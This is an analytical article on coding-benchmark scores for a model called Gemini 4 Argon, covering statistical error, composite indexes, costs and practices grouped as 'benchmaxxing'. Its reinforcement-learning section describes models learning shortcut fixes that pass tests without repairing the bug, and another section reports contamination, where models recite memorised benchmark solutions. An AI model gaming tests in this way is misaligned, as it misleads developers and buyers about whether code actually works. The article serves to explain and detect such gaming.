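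If two such models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Two equally good models would then differ by two points or more about 43 percent of the time, so a two-point lead, even if accurately reported, is weak evidence that one model is better.

However, the results are not independent, because both models attempt the same tasks. Both solve some easy tasks and both fail some hard ones, and these tasks don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one model solves 400 of the 500 tasks and the other solves 390, with 375 in common. They then differ on 40 tasks, 25 solved only by the first and 15 only by the second. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of 40, divided by 500, or about 1.3 points, which is half what it would be if the results were independent.

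The two-point lead is now about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the models had differed on only 14 tasks, with the first model solving 12 of them and the second solving two, the error would be about 0.75 points and the same lead would be good evidence of a real difference. This comparison requires a list of which tasks each model solved, and a table of percentages gives only the totals.

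Argon leads Opus by 3.7 points on DeepSWE, but the benchmark has only 113 tasks. The standard error is about 3.9 points for Argon's score and 4.1 for Opus's. If the results are independent, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 points, well over the lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least 3.7 points about half the time. Repeated attempts at each task would reduce the error from random variation between attempts, but not the error from having only 113 tasks.

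If each model had one attempt at each task, a task-by-task comparison could not show that this lead was statistically significant. Argon solved about four more tasks than Opus. The comparison would favor Argon most if it solved every task Opus solved, plus those four. Even then, if either model had been equally likely to solve each of the four, the same model would have solved all four by chance one time in eight. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. DeepSWE therefore supports the view that Argon was among the best coding models in September, but not that it was better than Opus or Astra.

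DeepSWE's developers wanted to avoid this problem. In their launch post, they complained that the top models on leading coding benchmarks scored so close together that their margins of error often overlapped. The new test did spread models out at first. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent of the problems and Google's small Gemini 3 Flash solved 5 percent. By the end of September, the three leading models in Google's table were again within four points of each other. The rise from 5 percent to Argon's 77.9 is far too large to be luck, even allowing for the difference in size between the two Google models, so Google's coding scores had clearly improved a lot, whether or not Argon was ahead of its rivals.

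The same caution applies to the benchmarks that Argon lost. A skeptic who dismisses its win on DeepSWE as noise should also be careful about treating its loss on FrontierSWE as proof of weakness, because FrontierSWE has only 34 tasks. If its scores are simple pass rates, the standard error of the gap between Argon and Astra is almost 12 points, which is larger than Astra's 10.5-point lead. If the benchmark gives partial credit, the error may be much smaller and the loss more meaningful.

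For the other two coding rows, we can estimate how many tasks it would take for the lead to be convincing, meaning at least two standard errors. If grading is pass-or-fail and results are independent, Opus's nine-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would need about 230 tasks. Argon's 1.6-point lead on Vibe Code Bench would need about 2,500, far more apps than a benchmark is likely to include. Both numbers would be lower if the models mostly pass and fail the same tasks. Still, Opus's lead is more credible than either of Argon's.

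Larger samples would not remove the other uncertainties. If one company ran its model in a better harness or at a higher reasoning setting, adding more tasks would not correct for the difference. The best remedy is for someone else to run all the models in the same way. Artificial Analysis does this for two of the four benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, as its *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* describes, so buyers do not have to rely only on what the laboratories publish.

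### Which rows test what the employees complained about

Bloomberg's sources said that Gemini 4 had trouble with certain coding tasks, and Google's own table is consistent with that. Argon trailed Astra by ten points on FrontierSWE and Opus by nine on Terminal-Bench. An employee who used it for 20-hour projects or long sequences of commands could have been disappointed, which would be consistent with these scores. The contrast Bloomberg described is sharpest for someone who had heard mainly about DeepSWE and the number of rows Argon won. But the sources did not say which tasks they meant, so the match may be a coincidence.

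The complaint about messy, everyday programming is harder to match to a benchmark. DeepSWE comes closest, since it uses real projects and short requests, and the agent has to navigate the code without guidance. Argon did best among the four models tested, which is modest evidence against the complaint. But every DeepSWE task is known to be solvable and comes with tests that define success. An engineer at Google may have to find out what a colleague meant by a request, or may discover halfway through that the request was a bad idea.

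Of the four benchmarks, only Vibe Code Bench seems likely to test much front-end design. The model builds an app from a description, and apps usually have screens and buttons that it has to design. FrontierSWE has visual reasoning tasks, but reasoning about an image is a different skill from laying out a page well. DeepSWE's slicing task and Terminal-Bench's graphene data don't involve a page.

Argon led on Vibe Code Bench, which is the best evidence in the table against the one employee who found it weak at front-end design. The strength of that evidence depends on how the apps were graded. A grader that checks only whether an app works would miss faults like the online shop's pale gray "Pay" button. The best models all scored around 90 percent, so most of their apps presumably worked, and the differences that bother a designer would be in what such a grader doesn't check. Testing the employee's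 complaint would require grading the pages themselves, for example by asking designers which of two models' versions of the same app they would rather give to customers.

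## How independent indexes ranked the model

Two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, tested Argon on benchmarks they chose. Each publishes a *composite index*, a weighted average of a model's scores on several benchmarks. Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 30 September, and by 14 October it was first on the Vals Index. Both results support the employees who thought Google had caught up. They are weaker evidence about its coding, which made up a fifth of the first index and a little over a third of the second.

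### What the Artificial Analysis index measured

On launch day the index combined ten benchmarks. The weights came from version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis had introduced earlier in September.

| Category | Benchmarks and weights | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, 30% | AA-Briefcase 15%, GDPval-AA 10%, AutomationBench-AA 5% | Produce office work such as reports and spreadsheets; operate business software |
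| Coding, 20% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 10%, SciCode 10% | Complete jobs at a command line; write Python for scientific problems |
| General, 30% | AA-Omniscience 15%, GDP.pdf 10%, AA-LCR 5% | Recall facts without inventing them; reason over long documents |
| Scientific reasoning, 20% | Humanity's Last Exam 10%, CritPt 10% | Answer very hard academic questions; solve research-level physics problems |

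Even the coding fifth of the index only partly tests the work a coding agent does. Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks cover machine learning, science, security, hardware and media as well as software. SciCode doesn't use an agent. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, the model receives a scientific problem, the code for the earlier steps and the first line of the next Python function, then writes that function in a single reply. It doesn't have to find the faulty part of a program or test a repair, as the agent fixing the online shop's bug did, so at most a tenth of the index tested coding agents.

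Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and tries to give every model the same conditions. On Terminal-Bench, each model attempts every task three times in mini-swe-agent, the simple harness that DeepSWE also uses. In Google's tables, by contrast, rivals' scores may come from different harnesses. Artificial Analysis's method offers less protection against benchmaxxing. Tests with private tasks or answers carried 45 percent of the index's weight, but both coding benchmarks were public, so any laboratory could study them.

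### Argon's position at launch

Artificial Analysis tested Argon before the public could use it. The table compares Argon's overall score and its result on Terminal-Bench, the more relevant of the two coding tests, with those of other leading models.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 57 |
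| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 57 or lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | about 4 |

Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class, and 12 more than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had failed almost every task on Terminal-Bench, but Argon came within seven points of the leader. The July complaint that Google was far behind in coding no longer applied to this kind of task.

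Argon and Astra tied behind two Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet. Artificial Analysis' launch article compared Argon's overall score with OpenAI's models and correctly described Google as back among the top three laboratories. Opus led Argon by five points, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Sonnet, which Anthropic sells as a cheaper alternative to Opus, led by three, according to Artificial Analysis' post of 28 September, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.1 was level with Argon, although Fable's figures date from the first release of version 4.3, before Artificial Analysis made small changes to how it rates office work.

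Artificial Analysis' page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* ranked Google's model eighth of 223 entries. That rank understates how well the model did, because the company lists some models several times, once for each reasoning setting.

### Where Argon gained and lost points

Opus led Argon by nine points on Terminal-Bench in Google's October table, but by three when Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same harness. Some of that nine-point lead may have come from a better harness or different settings. Chance could also explain the difference, since the benchmark has only 66 tasks. Argon's score was nearly the same in both tables, so there is no sign that Google exaggerated it.

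Argon did best at operating business software. On AutomationBench-AA it came first with 78 percent, ahead of Sonnet at 71 and Astra at 68.5. The 657 tasks take place in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets none for a task if it breaks a rule, such as by changing something it should have left alone. Argon's score is evidence that it can carry out a long series of steps carefully, which programming also requires.

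Argon's result was more mixed on AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the grading. Argon met 65 percent of the specific requirements, the highest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded. But its combined score was only 1494 on an Elo scale, in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work to another's. Its presentation rating of 1308 lowered the combined score, while the quality of its analysis was rated 1576.

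One employee had told Bloomberg that the model was weak at front-end design. Argon's low mark for presentation reflects a similar fault, since its work met the task's requirements but looked less professional than its rivals'. The mark doesn't confirm the employee's criticism, though, because the task was a business report rather than a web page.

Office projects, which AA-Briefcase tests, probably explain most of Sonnet's three-point lead on the index. In late October, Sonnet's AA-Briefcase rating was 1812 and Argon's was 1483. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 20 to get a score out of 100, which gives Sonnet 65.6 and Argon 49.2. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15 percent, so the difference is worth about 2.5 points on the index. If the ratings were similar in September, coding accounted for less than one point of the lead.

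Coding also had little to do with the tie with Astra. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent and Astra's was 51 percent, which means Argon was much more likely to decline a question it could not answer correctly. Avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5 percent in the index, so this advantage raised Argon's total by 1.8 points relative to Astra's. Argon also answered fewer questions correctly, which lowered its relative total by 1.3 points, and its lower score on Terminal-Bench took off another 0.2. A programmer might well value a model that declines to guess, but the tie does not show that the two models are equally good at coding.

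### How an average can hide a gap in coding

Suppose an index gives coding a weight of 25 percent. Model A scores 60 on coding and averages 50 on everything else. Model B scores 48 on coding and averages 54 on the rest.

- Model A: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 50 = 52.5
- Model B: 0.25 × 48 + 0.75 × 54 = 52.5

The models tie, although A is 12 points better at coding, because B is slightly better across the other three quarters of the index. A company buying a model for its programmers should choose A, but it couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

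The same test scores can also produce a different order, depending on how much weight a publisher gives coding. If coding counts for 20 percent, as it did on the Artificial Analysis index at Argon's launch, B leads 52.8 to 52.0. If it counts for about 37 percent, as on the Vals Index, A leads by roughly 53.7 to 51.8.

Argon's scores show no sign that it trailed Astra by 12 points in coding. It trailed by two on Terminal-Bench, which was half of the coding category, so a 12-point gap would require it to trail by about 22 on SciCode. That is possible, since the launch article gives no SciCode score for Argon, but it would be surprising for two models so close on the other coding test. Sonnet is more likely to have led Argon by 12 points in coding, because it led by seven on Terminal-Bench but by only three on the index.

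### The Vals Index

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) is a weighted average of a model's scores in four fields. Vals AI bases the weights on the shares of US gross domestic product that come from finance, information, legal services and accounting. The weights are 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding, 1.2 for legal work and 0.5 for tax, which add up to 15.3.

Finance therefore makes up 52 percent of the index, coding 37 percent, legal work 8 percent and tax 3 percent. Vals AI itself calls this a "vast oversimplification" of AI's economic effects. The weight for coding is especially rough, because the information sector also includes businesses such as film and broadcasting, and many programmers work for banks and hospitals.

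The coding score is the unweighted average of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Vibe Code Bench, and Code Migration. The Artificial Analysis index also uses Terminal-Bench 4.0. Code Migration is a private test in which the agent moves existing programs to another programming language. Some of the programs are written in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use.

In mid-October Argon led the Vals AI index with 68.90, according to The Stochastic Parrot, and Sonnet was second with 67.04. On the Artificial Analysis index, Sonnet had been three points ahead. Argon did better on the Vals AI index because that index includes legal and tax work, where Argon is strong, and has no tests of physics or general knowledge. Coding can't explain the difference, since Vals AI gives it more weight than Artificial Analysis does and Sonnet scores higher on Terminal-Bench.

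Vals AI published a revised index on 19 October. Its table of 25 November shows the breakdown of each model's total. The averages for finance, coding and legal work are calculated from the individual benchmarks.

| Scores in percent | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
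| Code Migration | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 87.4 |
| **Coding average** | 69.1 | 71.7 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Finance average | 71.3 | 66.6 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Legal average | 41.0 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| Tax | 49.2 | 20.7 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| **Vals Index** | 67.4 | 63.6 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

Argon scored lowest of the four models on all three coding benchmarks. It still beat Astra by almost four points overall, because it did better in finance and much better in law and tax. Someone choosing between these two for programming would pick the wrong model by the overall index, and would do better to use the individual scores listed above it.

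Sonnet led Argon by two points on the index but by more than eight in coding, so the average hid a considerable gap. Code Migration contributed the most to that gap, with Sonnet 13 points ahead. Moving a large old program to a new language is a common and tedious job in big companies, and an engineer who tried both models on such a job might reasonably be disappointed with Argon. However, Bloomberg's sources did not name the tasks the model struggled with, and they may never have tried Sonnet.

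The November scores also weaken one piece of evidence for Argon. In Google's October table, Argon led Vibe Code Bench with 91.9 percent. Vals AI now uses version 1.1 of that benchmark, on which all the leading models score lower, and Argon trails Astra by two points and Opus by three. These gaps are small enough to be luck, but Argon's October lead over its best rival was even smaller, at 1.6 points, so it was always weak evidence against the complaint about front-end design.

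### What happened when the weights changed

Both companies revise their indexes often, which can change a model's rank even when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis gave coding 25 percent of the weight in January 2026, 24 percent in June and 20 percent in September. Vals AI counted Vibe Code Bench as half of its coding score in May and as a third from August. The companies have good reasons for revising, such as replacing tests that have become too easy.

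Argon lost ground in two revised indexes in October. After Vals AI's revision, Sonnet and Opus moved ahead of it. Then, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, which raised the weight of coding to 25 percent again. It dropped SciCode and added FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that grades whether the people who maintain a project would accept the agent's code into it. On the new version, Opus scored 58, Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 and Argon 50. Argon had tied with Astra four weeks earlier and now trailed it by seven points.

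Raschka (2026), whose gallery of language models includes these scores, warns that results from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so Argon's fall from 53 to 50 does not show that it got worse. The ranking within version 5 is a fair comparison and is less favorable to Argon than the launch result.

The new coding test, FrontierCode, probably accounts for less than half of the seven points. Astra scored 42 percent on it, and the announcement does not give Argon's score. If Argon had scored only 28 percent, the best result for any model the public can download, the difference would have lowered its index score by about two points. Terminal-Bench-Science, another new component, may have lowered it by almost as much. Argon trailed Astra on that benchmark by 10.5 points in Google's own table, which equals 1.6 points on the index at a weight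 of 15 percent.

### What the scores cost

At launch, the best reason to choose Argon over Astra was its lower cost. Argon cost $1.99 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Astra cost $3.26. Cost per task is an average over the index's benchmarks, using the same weights as the scores.

Argon was cheaper because Google charged less per token. It produced more tokens per task than Astra, averaging 62,000 against 27,000. At the launch price of $10 per million tokens, that output cost about 62 cents. Most of the remaining $1.37 was for input. An agent's input adds up quickly because the harness normally resends the whole job so far at every step, although Google discounted text it had already processed by 95 percent.

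The launch discount ran until 30 November. Since then developers have paid the standard price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which brings the cost per task to $3.98. Argon now costs about 22 percent more than Astra on the test where they tied. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower, costs less than a fifth as much as Argon.

Opus has the same standard price per token as Argon but cost $5.98 per task because it used far more tokens. A developer who wants the strongest coding model must decide whether Opus's extra points are worth paying half as much again. Tasks in version 5 cost more, but in similar proportions across the models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Argon at $7.68 per task at the standard price, Astra at $6.25 and Opus at $10.04.

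Vals AI's figures from 25 November were more favorable to Argon, which cost $10.58 per test, compared with $21.28 for Astra and $24.77 for Opus. If Vals AI used the discounted price that still applied that day, Argon's cost has since risen to about $21, almost the same as Astra's. Argon was also slower than Astra, averaging 45 minutes per test to Astra's 34.

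## How development aimed at tests raises scores

Two insiders thought Gemini 4 suffered from benchmaxxing, but other outlets' accounts of Bloomberg's report do not specify what the insiders believed Google had done. The word covers several practices. A laboratory can raise a score by accident, if it trains a model on public code that contains the answers, or on purpose, by testing ten versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Some practices leave the model no better at programming, while others improve it, though perhaps only at the kind of work the benchmark contains.

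### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or their solutions. Suppose the online shop had published its code, including the repair that stops customers from using SAVE10 twice. A benchmark builder could turn that repair into a task, and a laboratory could train a model on the same public files. The model might then reproduce the repair from memory. It would get one more task right but would be hardly any better at repairing other shops' code. This can happen without anyone planning it, because laboratories and benchmark builders collect code from the same websites.

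OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that this has happened. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate task. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

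At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, look for a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

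That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of the benchmark's 500. If no programmer could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn without it would be about 84 percent, just above what the best model had already reached.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even the faulty tasks. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had added this parameter. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

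OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It had GPT-5 question them about every task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged whether their answers contained details they could only have learned in training. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem and the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, but OpenAI used a separate model to check the worst cases for leaks and reviewed its published examples by hand.

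A Google model's training data therefore included some of the benchmark's tasks, as did its rivals'. The published examples do not show how many tasks each model had memorized. The 59.4 percent also applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so the whole benchmark is less faulty than that figure suggests. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. None of the four coding rows in Google's October table is from this benchmark, so the audit is not evidence against Argon's scores.

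Outsiders can look for contamination as OpenAI did, by asking a model to recite tasks it should never have seen. They can also compare its scores on old public tasks with its scores on equally hard new ones. Artificial Analysis did something similar in October with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, then added new ones. Scores fell by an average of two points and a median of 0.6. Removing easy questions would have lowered scores anyway, so contamination had probably raised them very little. But most of that test had been private from the start, unlike the older coding benchmarks.

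### Training on similar tasks

A laboratory can keep every benchmark task out of its training data and still prepare a model for the benchmark. It might hire programmers to write thousands of tasks in the style of DeepSWE, each with a brief request, an existing project and a set of tests. The model would get a lot of practice at similar tasks without ever seeing a DeepSWE answer.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such practice on conversation, not coding. They studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The Arena data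 brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

The model did get better at answering the questions that Arena visitors ask. This helps a company whose customers ask the same questions, but a company that needs help with contracts would benefit little. An outsider can check whether the improvement extends to other work by testing the model on tasks of similar difficulty but a different form. If its score drops much more than rival models' scores do, the improvement may be limited to Arena-style questions. A drop alone is weak evidence, because the new tasks may be harder for every model.

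Google's change to Gemini 3.5 Pro's training data in June could be an example of this practice or an attempt to build a better product. The Next Web does not report what the new data contained, and the change did not concern Argon.

### Reinforcement learning against automatic tests

*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. In coding, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program tests each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. It suits programming well because a computer can run the tests millions of times without a person reading the code.

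The weakness is that the reward depends only on the tests. Suppose the training task is the shop's discount bug, and the only new test enters SAVE10 twice. One attempt makes the checkout reject any discount code that the order already has. Another adds a line that rejects only a second SAVE10, so a customer could still enter WELCOME5 twice. Both attempts pass the test and earn the same reward. If the model finds the shortcut more often than the proper repair, training will make shortcuts more common.

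Most attempts that pass good tests are real repairs, so this kind of training usually improves a model's programming as well as its score. If the model uses shortcuts to pass some of the new tasks, its score rises more than its ability. OpenAI listed resistance to "shortcut solutions" among the qualities of a perfect test, and conceded that such tests are very difficult to write. A developer can detect shortcuts by writing tests that the benchmark doesn't have, such as one that enters WELCOME5 twice, and counting how many of the model's passing solutions fail them.

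This form of benchmaxxing can occur even when a laboratory wants only to make its model useful. If the tests used in training are too easy to satisfy, the model can do well on tests but disappoint in daily work. The two insiders might have mistaken this for a deliberate attempt to raise scores.

### Tuning the harness

A laboratory can also improve the software around the model without changing the model itself. It can rewrite the instructions, allow more time, or have the harness restart an agent that gets stuck. In an early example from *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026), the researchers behind SWE-agent, a coding harness, raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points. That gain is larger than the gap between Argon and the best rival on three of Google's four coding rows.

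Marie also found large differences between the scores that companies had published for the same model on benchmarks of the same name. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9 percent on AutomationBench, a test of operating business software, while Meta reported 50.3 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic reported 75.4 percent and Meta 68.3 percent. Differences in the harness, the budget or the version of the benchmark could have caused these gaps, but differences in ability could not, because the scores were for the same model.

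Customers benefit from a better harness only if they use it. A harness built for Terminal-Bench might retry failed commands in a way that suits the benchmark's tasks but would be dangerous on a company's live database. Running every model in the same plain harness exposes this kind of tuning. Argon's Terminal-Bench score barely changed when Artificial Analysis tested it this way, which suggests that a specially tuned harness contributed little to Google's figure.

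### Choosing the best of several versions

Near the end of development, a laboratory usually has several versions of a model that differ in their final training. If it tests all of them on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, even if every test was fair.

Suppose a company has ten versions, each of which would solve 80 percent of all the tasks of a certain kind. On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so one version might score 78 and another 82 by luck. If their errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the highest of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

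expected best score = 80 + 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 82.8

The company can announce 82.8 percent for a model whose true pass rate is 80, a gain of 2.8 points without improving the model. The expected gain is about one point with two versions and about 3.6 with 27, so the first few extra versions add the most.

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to solve the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. If their results overlapped as much as those of the two models in the earlier example, where the overlap halved the standard error of the gap, the gain from choosing the best of ten versions would also halve, to about 1.4 points. The gain can still be considerable on a small benchmark. Argon's standard error on DeepSWE's 113 tasks was about 3.9 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good versions would add about six points if their errors were independent,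 and about three with that much overlap. Argon led Opus by 3.7 points on that benchmark. No public evidence shows that Google chose Argon this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have selected their own models similarly.

Google has tested many versions of Gemini on a public leaderboard before. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several models privately without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, nearly all of them versions of Gemini.

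The researchers also tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four models from other developers ranked between the copies, so luck alone could have changed where those four ranked. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing among many versions, but the paper gives two inconsistent results, about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 points for 20. The real experiment is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect, although it involved only two pairs of models.

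Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Their findings, which concern visitors' votes early in 2025, show that Google could have selected Gemini models by score and that a company could move up the ranking by doing so. The findings don't cover how Google prepared Argon for coding tests.

Selection does not make a model worse. If the versions differ in ability, the one with the highest score is probably among the better ones, at least at the benchmark's kind of task. An outsider can detect the exaggeration by testing the released model on new tasks, where its advantage from luck should disappear. Rerunning the old tasks is less useful, because the chosen version may have scored well only because those particular tasks suited it. The close match between Artificial Analysis' and Google's Terminal-Bench scores therefore doesn't rule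 out selection.

### Publishing only favorable results

Finally, a company can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the 12 that its model won. The published scores are accurate and the model is unchanged, but buyers overestimate it. The choice of rivals can have the same effect. Google, for example, omitted Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot also found rivals' names only in the images of Google's launch posts, not in the text. Still, Google published Argon's result on FrontierSWE, which a company determined to hide its model's weaknesses would not have done.

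Readers can check whether a company dropped any benchmarks it reported for its previous model. A missing score can have an innocent explanation, though. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because it had found the benchmark unreliable, but someone who noticed only the missing score might have suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

### Why laboratories aim at tests

According to 鲍, Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told Bloomberg that a laboratory with a high benchmark score is like a parent boasting about a child's result on the SAT, the American college admission test, which does not translate into real-world performance. Chen considers the problem extremely harmful. 鲍 attributes it to customers, who rely on benchmark scores to decide which model is best and so give laboratories a reason to concentrate on those scores.

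This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A buyer can read a table of scores in a minute, but would need weeks to find out how well a model maintains the company's own software. A laboratory that makes its model easier to work with may therefore have no score that shows the improvement. Researchers also need a number to judge whether a change to the model has helped, so scores influence development even if nobody is thinking about sales.

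Chen has a commercial interest in this argument, because a laboratory that loses faith in its current tests and training data is a likely customer for his company, Surge AI. Surge sells services for training models, supplies human experts and builds benchmarks, according to the menu above its post *DAYJOB* (2026). *DAYJOB* introduces a new test of tax work by observing that real tax work is messy. Artificial Analysis (2026) added another Surge test, GDP.pdf, to its index in September. Chen's interest is a reason to want other evidence, but not to dismiss what he told Bloomberg, because his business also gives him a good view of what laboratories ask for.

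The comparison with the SAT is also less damning than Chen intends. A student who works through hundreds of algebra problems learns algebra, unlike one who memorizes a stolen answer sheet. Similarly, a model that has practiced on thousands of realistic programming tasks may well have become better at programming. If a benchmark resembled the customers' work closely enough, preparing for it would be the same as preparing for the job, and "benchmaxxing" would be much less of a criticism.

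The strength of this defense depends on how varied the practice was. Training on repairs to 12 Python projects may teach a model conventions specific to those projects. DeepSWE covers 91 projects in five languages, so a laboratory that trained for it would have to teach skills that carry over more widely. But every DeepSWE task has a clear request and a set of tests, and practice on such tasks may not make a model more useful to an engineer who is unsure what to ask for. The experiment by Singh and colleagues supports both sides, since their model improved greatly at one kind of question and little at others.

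### Evidence about Argon itself

There appears to be no direct evidence that Google trained Argon on benchmark tasks or chose it for its scores, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Google's models have done unusually well on DeepSWE, the coding test on which Argon set a record. In Marie's list of scores that companies published in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 73.7 percent, about the same as Astra's 74.1 and well above Fable 5.1's 67.4. Yet Flash trailed Astra by 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Heavy training on tasks like DeepSWE's would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in coding that the models' other skills didn't match. Google had said in August that it was concentrating on coding. Marie warns that the companies ran these tests under different conditions.

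Private tests are a better check because a laboratory cannot train on tasks it has never seen. Argon met a record share of requirements on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark whose office projects are private. This counts in its favor, because a model that was good only at familiar public tests would not have managed it.

Benchmarks with private tasks or answers made up 60 percent of the weight of the revised index on which Argon fell seven points behind Astra in October. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Argon scored 25.7 percent on the index's new coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, which explains about 2.4 of the seven points. The table compares these results with those on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are public. Artificial Analysis ran both tests.

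| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0, public (percent) | FrontierCode 2.0, private (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57 | 25.7 |

Argon trailed Astra by two points on the public test and by 16 on the private one. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dropped even further, from first on the public test to last of these five on the private one. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, connects Kimi's fall from fourth to ninth on the overall index with the effort to curb benchmaxxing. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who wrote that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority. That could explain Kimi's poor results on the index's science tests, but not its score on FrontierCode.

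The 16-point gap between Argon and Astra on FrontierCode is probably not luck. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, so the gap's standard error is at most about 5.7 points if the two results are independent. The difference between this gap and the one on Terminal-Bench is much less certain, because Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks. If all four scores are independent and each model's repeated attempts at a task mostly agree, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to prove that Argon did relatively worse on private tests.

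Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, makes a company-wide habit of benchmaxxing harder to believe. One day after the new index appeared, Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on it with 59 points, ahead of Opus. The index is mostly private, so Google could hardly have reached first place by memorizing public tests. Carbon did not lead in coding, but in Google's own harness it scored 51 percent on an earlier version of FrontierCode, second to Opus's 56. But Carbon is a different model, and Google may have corrected a fault that Argon still has.

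FrontierCode differs from Terminal-Bench in more than privacy. It tests whether maintainers would accept the code, and one serious objection reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the code works. Argon could therefore have scored badly without any benchmaxxing, just by writing working code that maintainers would not want to keep.

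## What everyday coding demands that tests leave out

Hidden tests check only part of what a project needs from a code change, so a model can score well without cheating, on tasks it has never seen, and still disappoint the programmers who use it.

### From a vague request to a merged change

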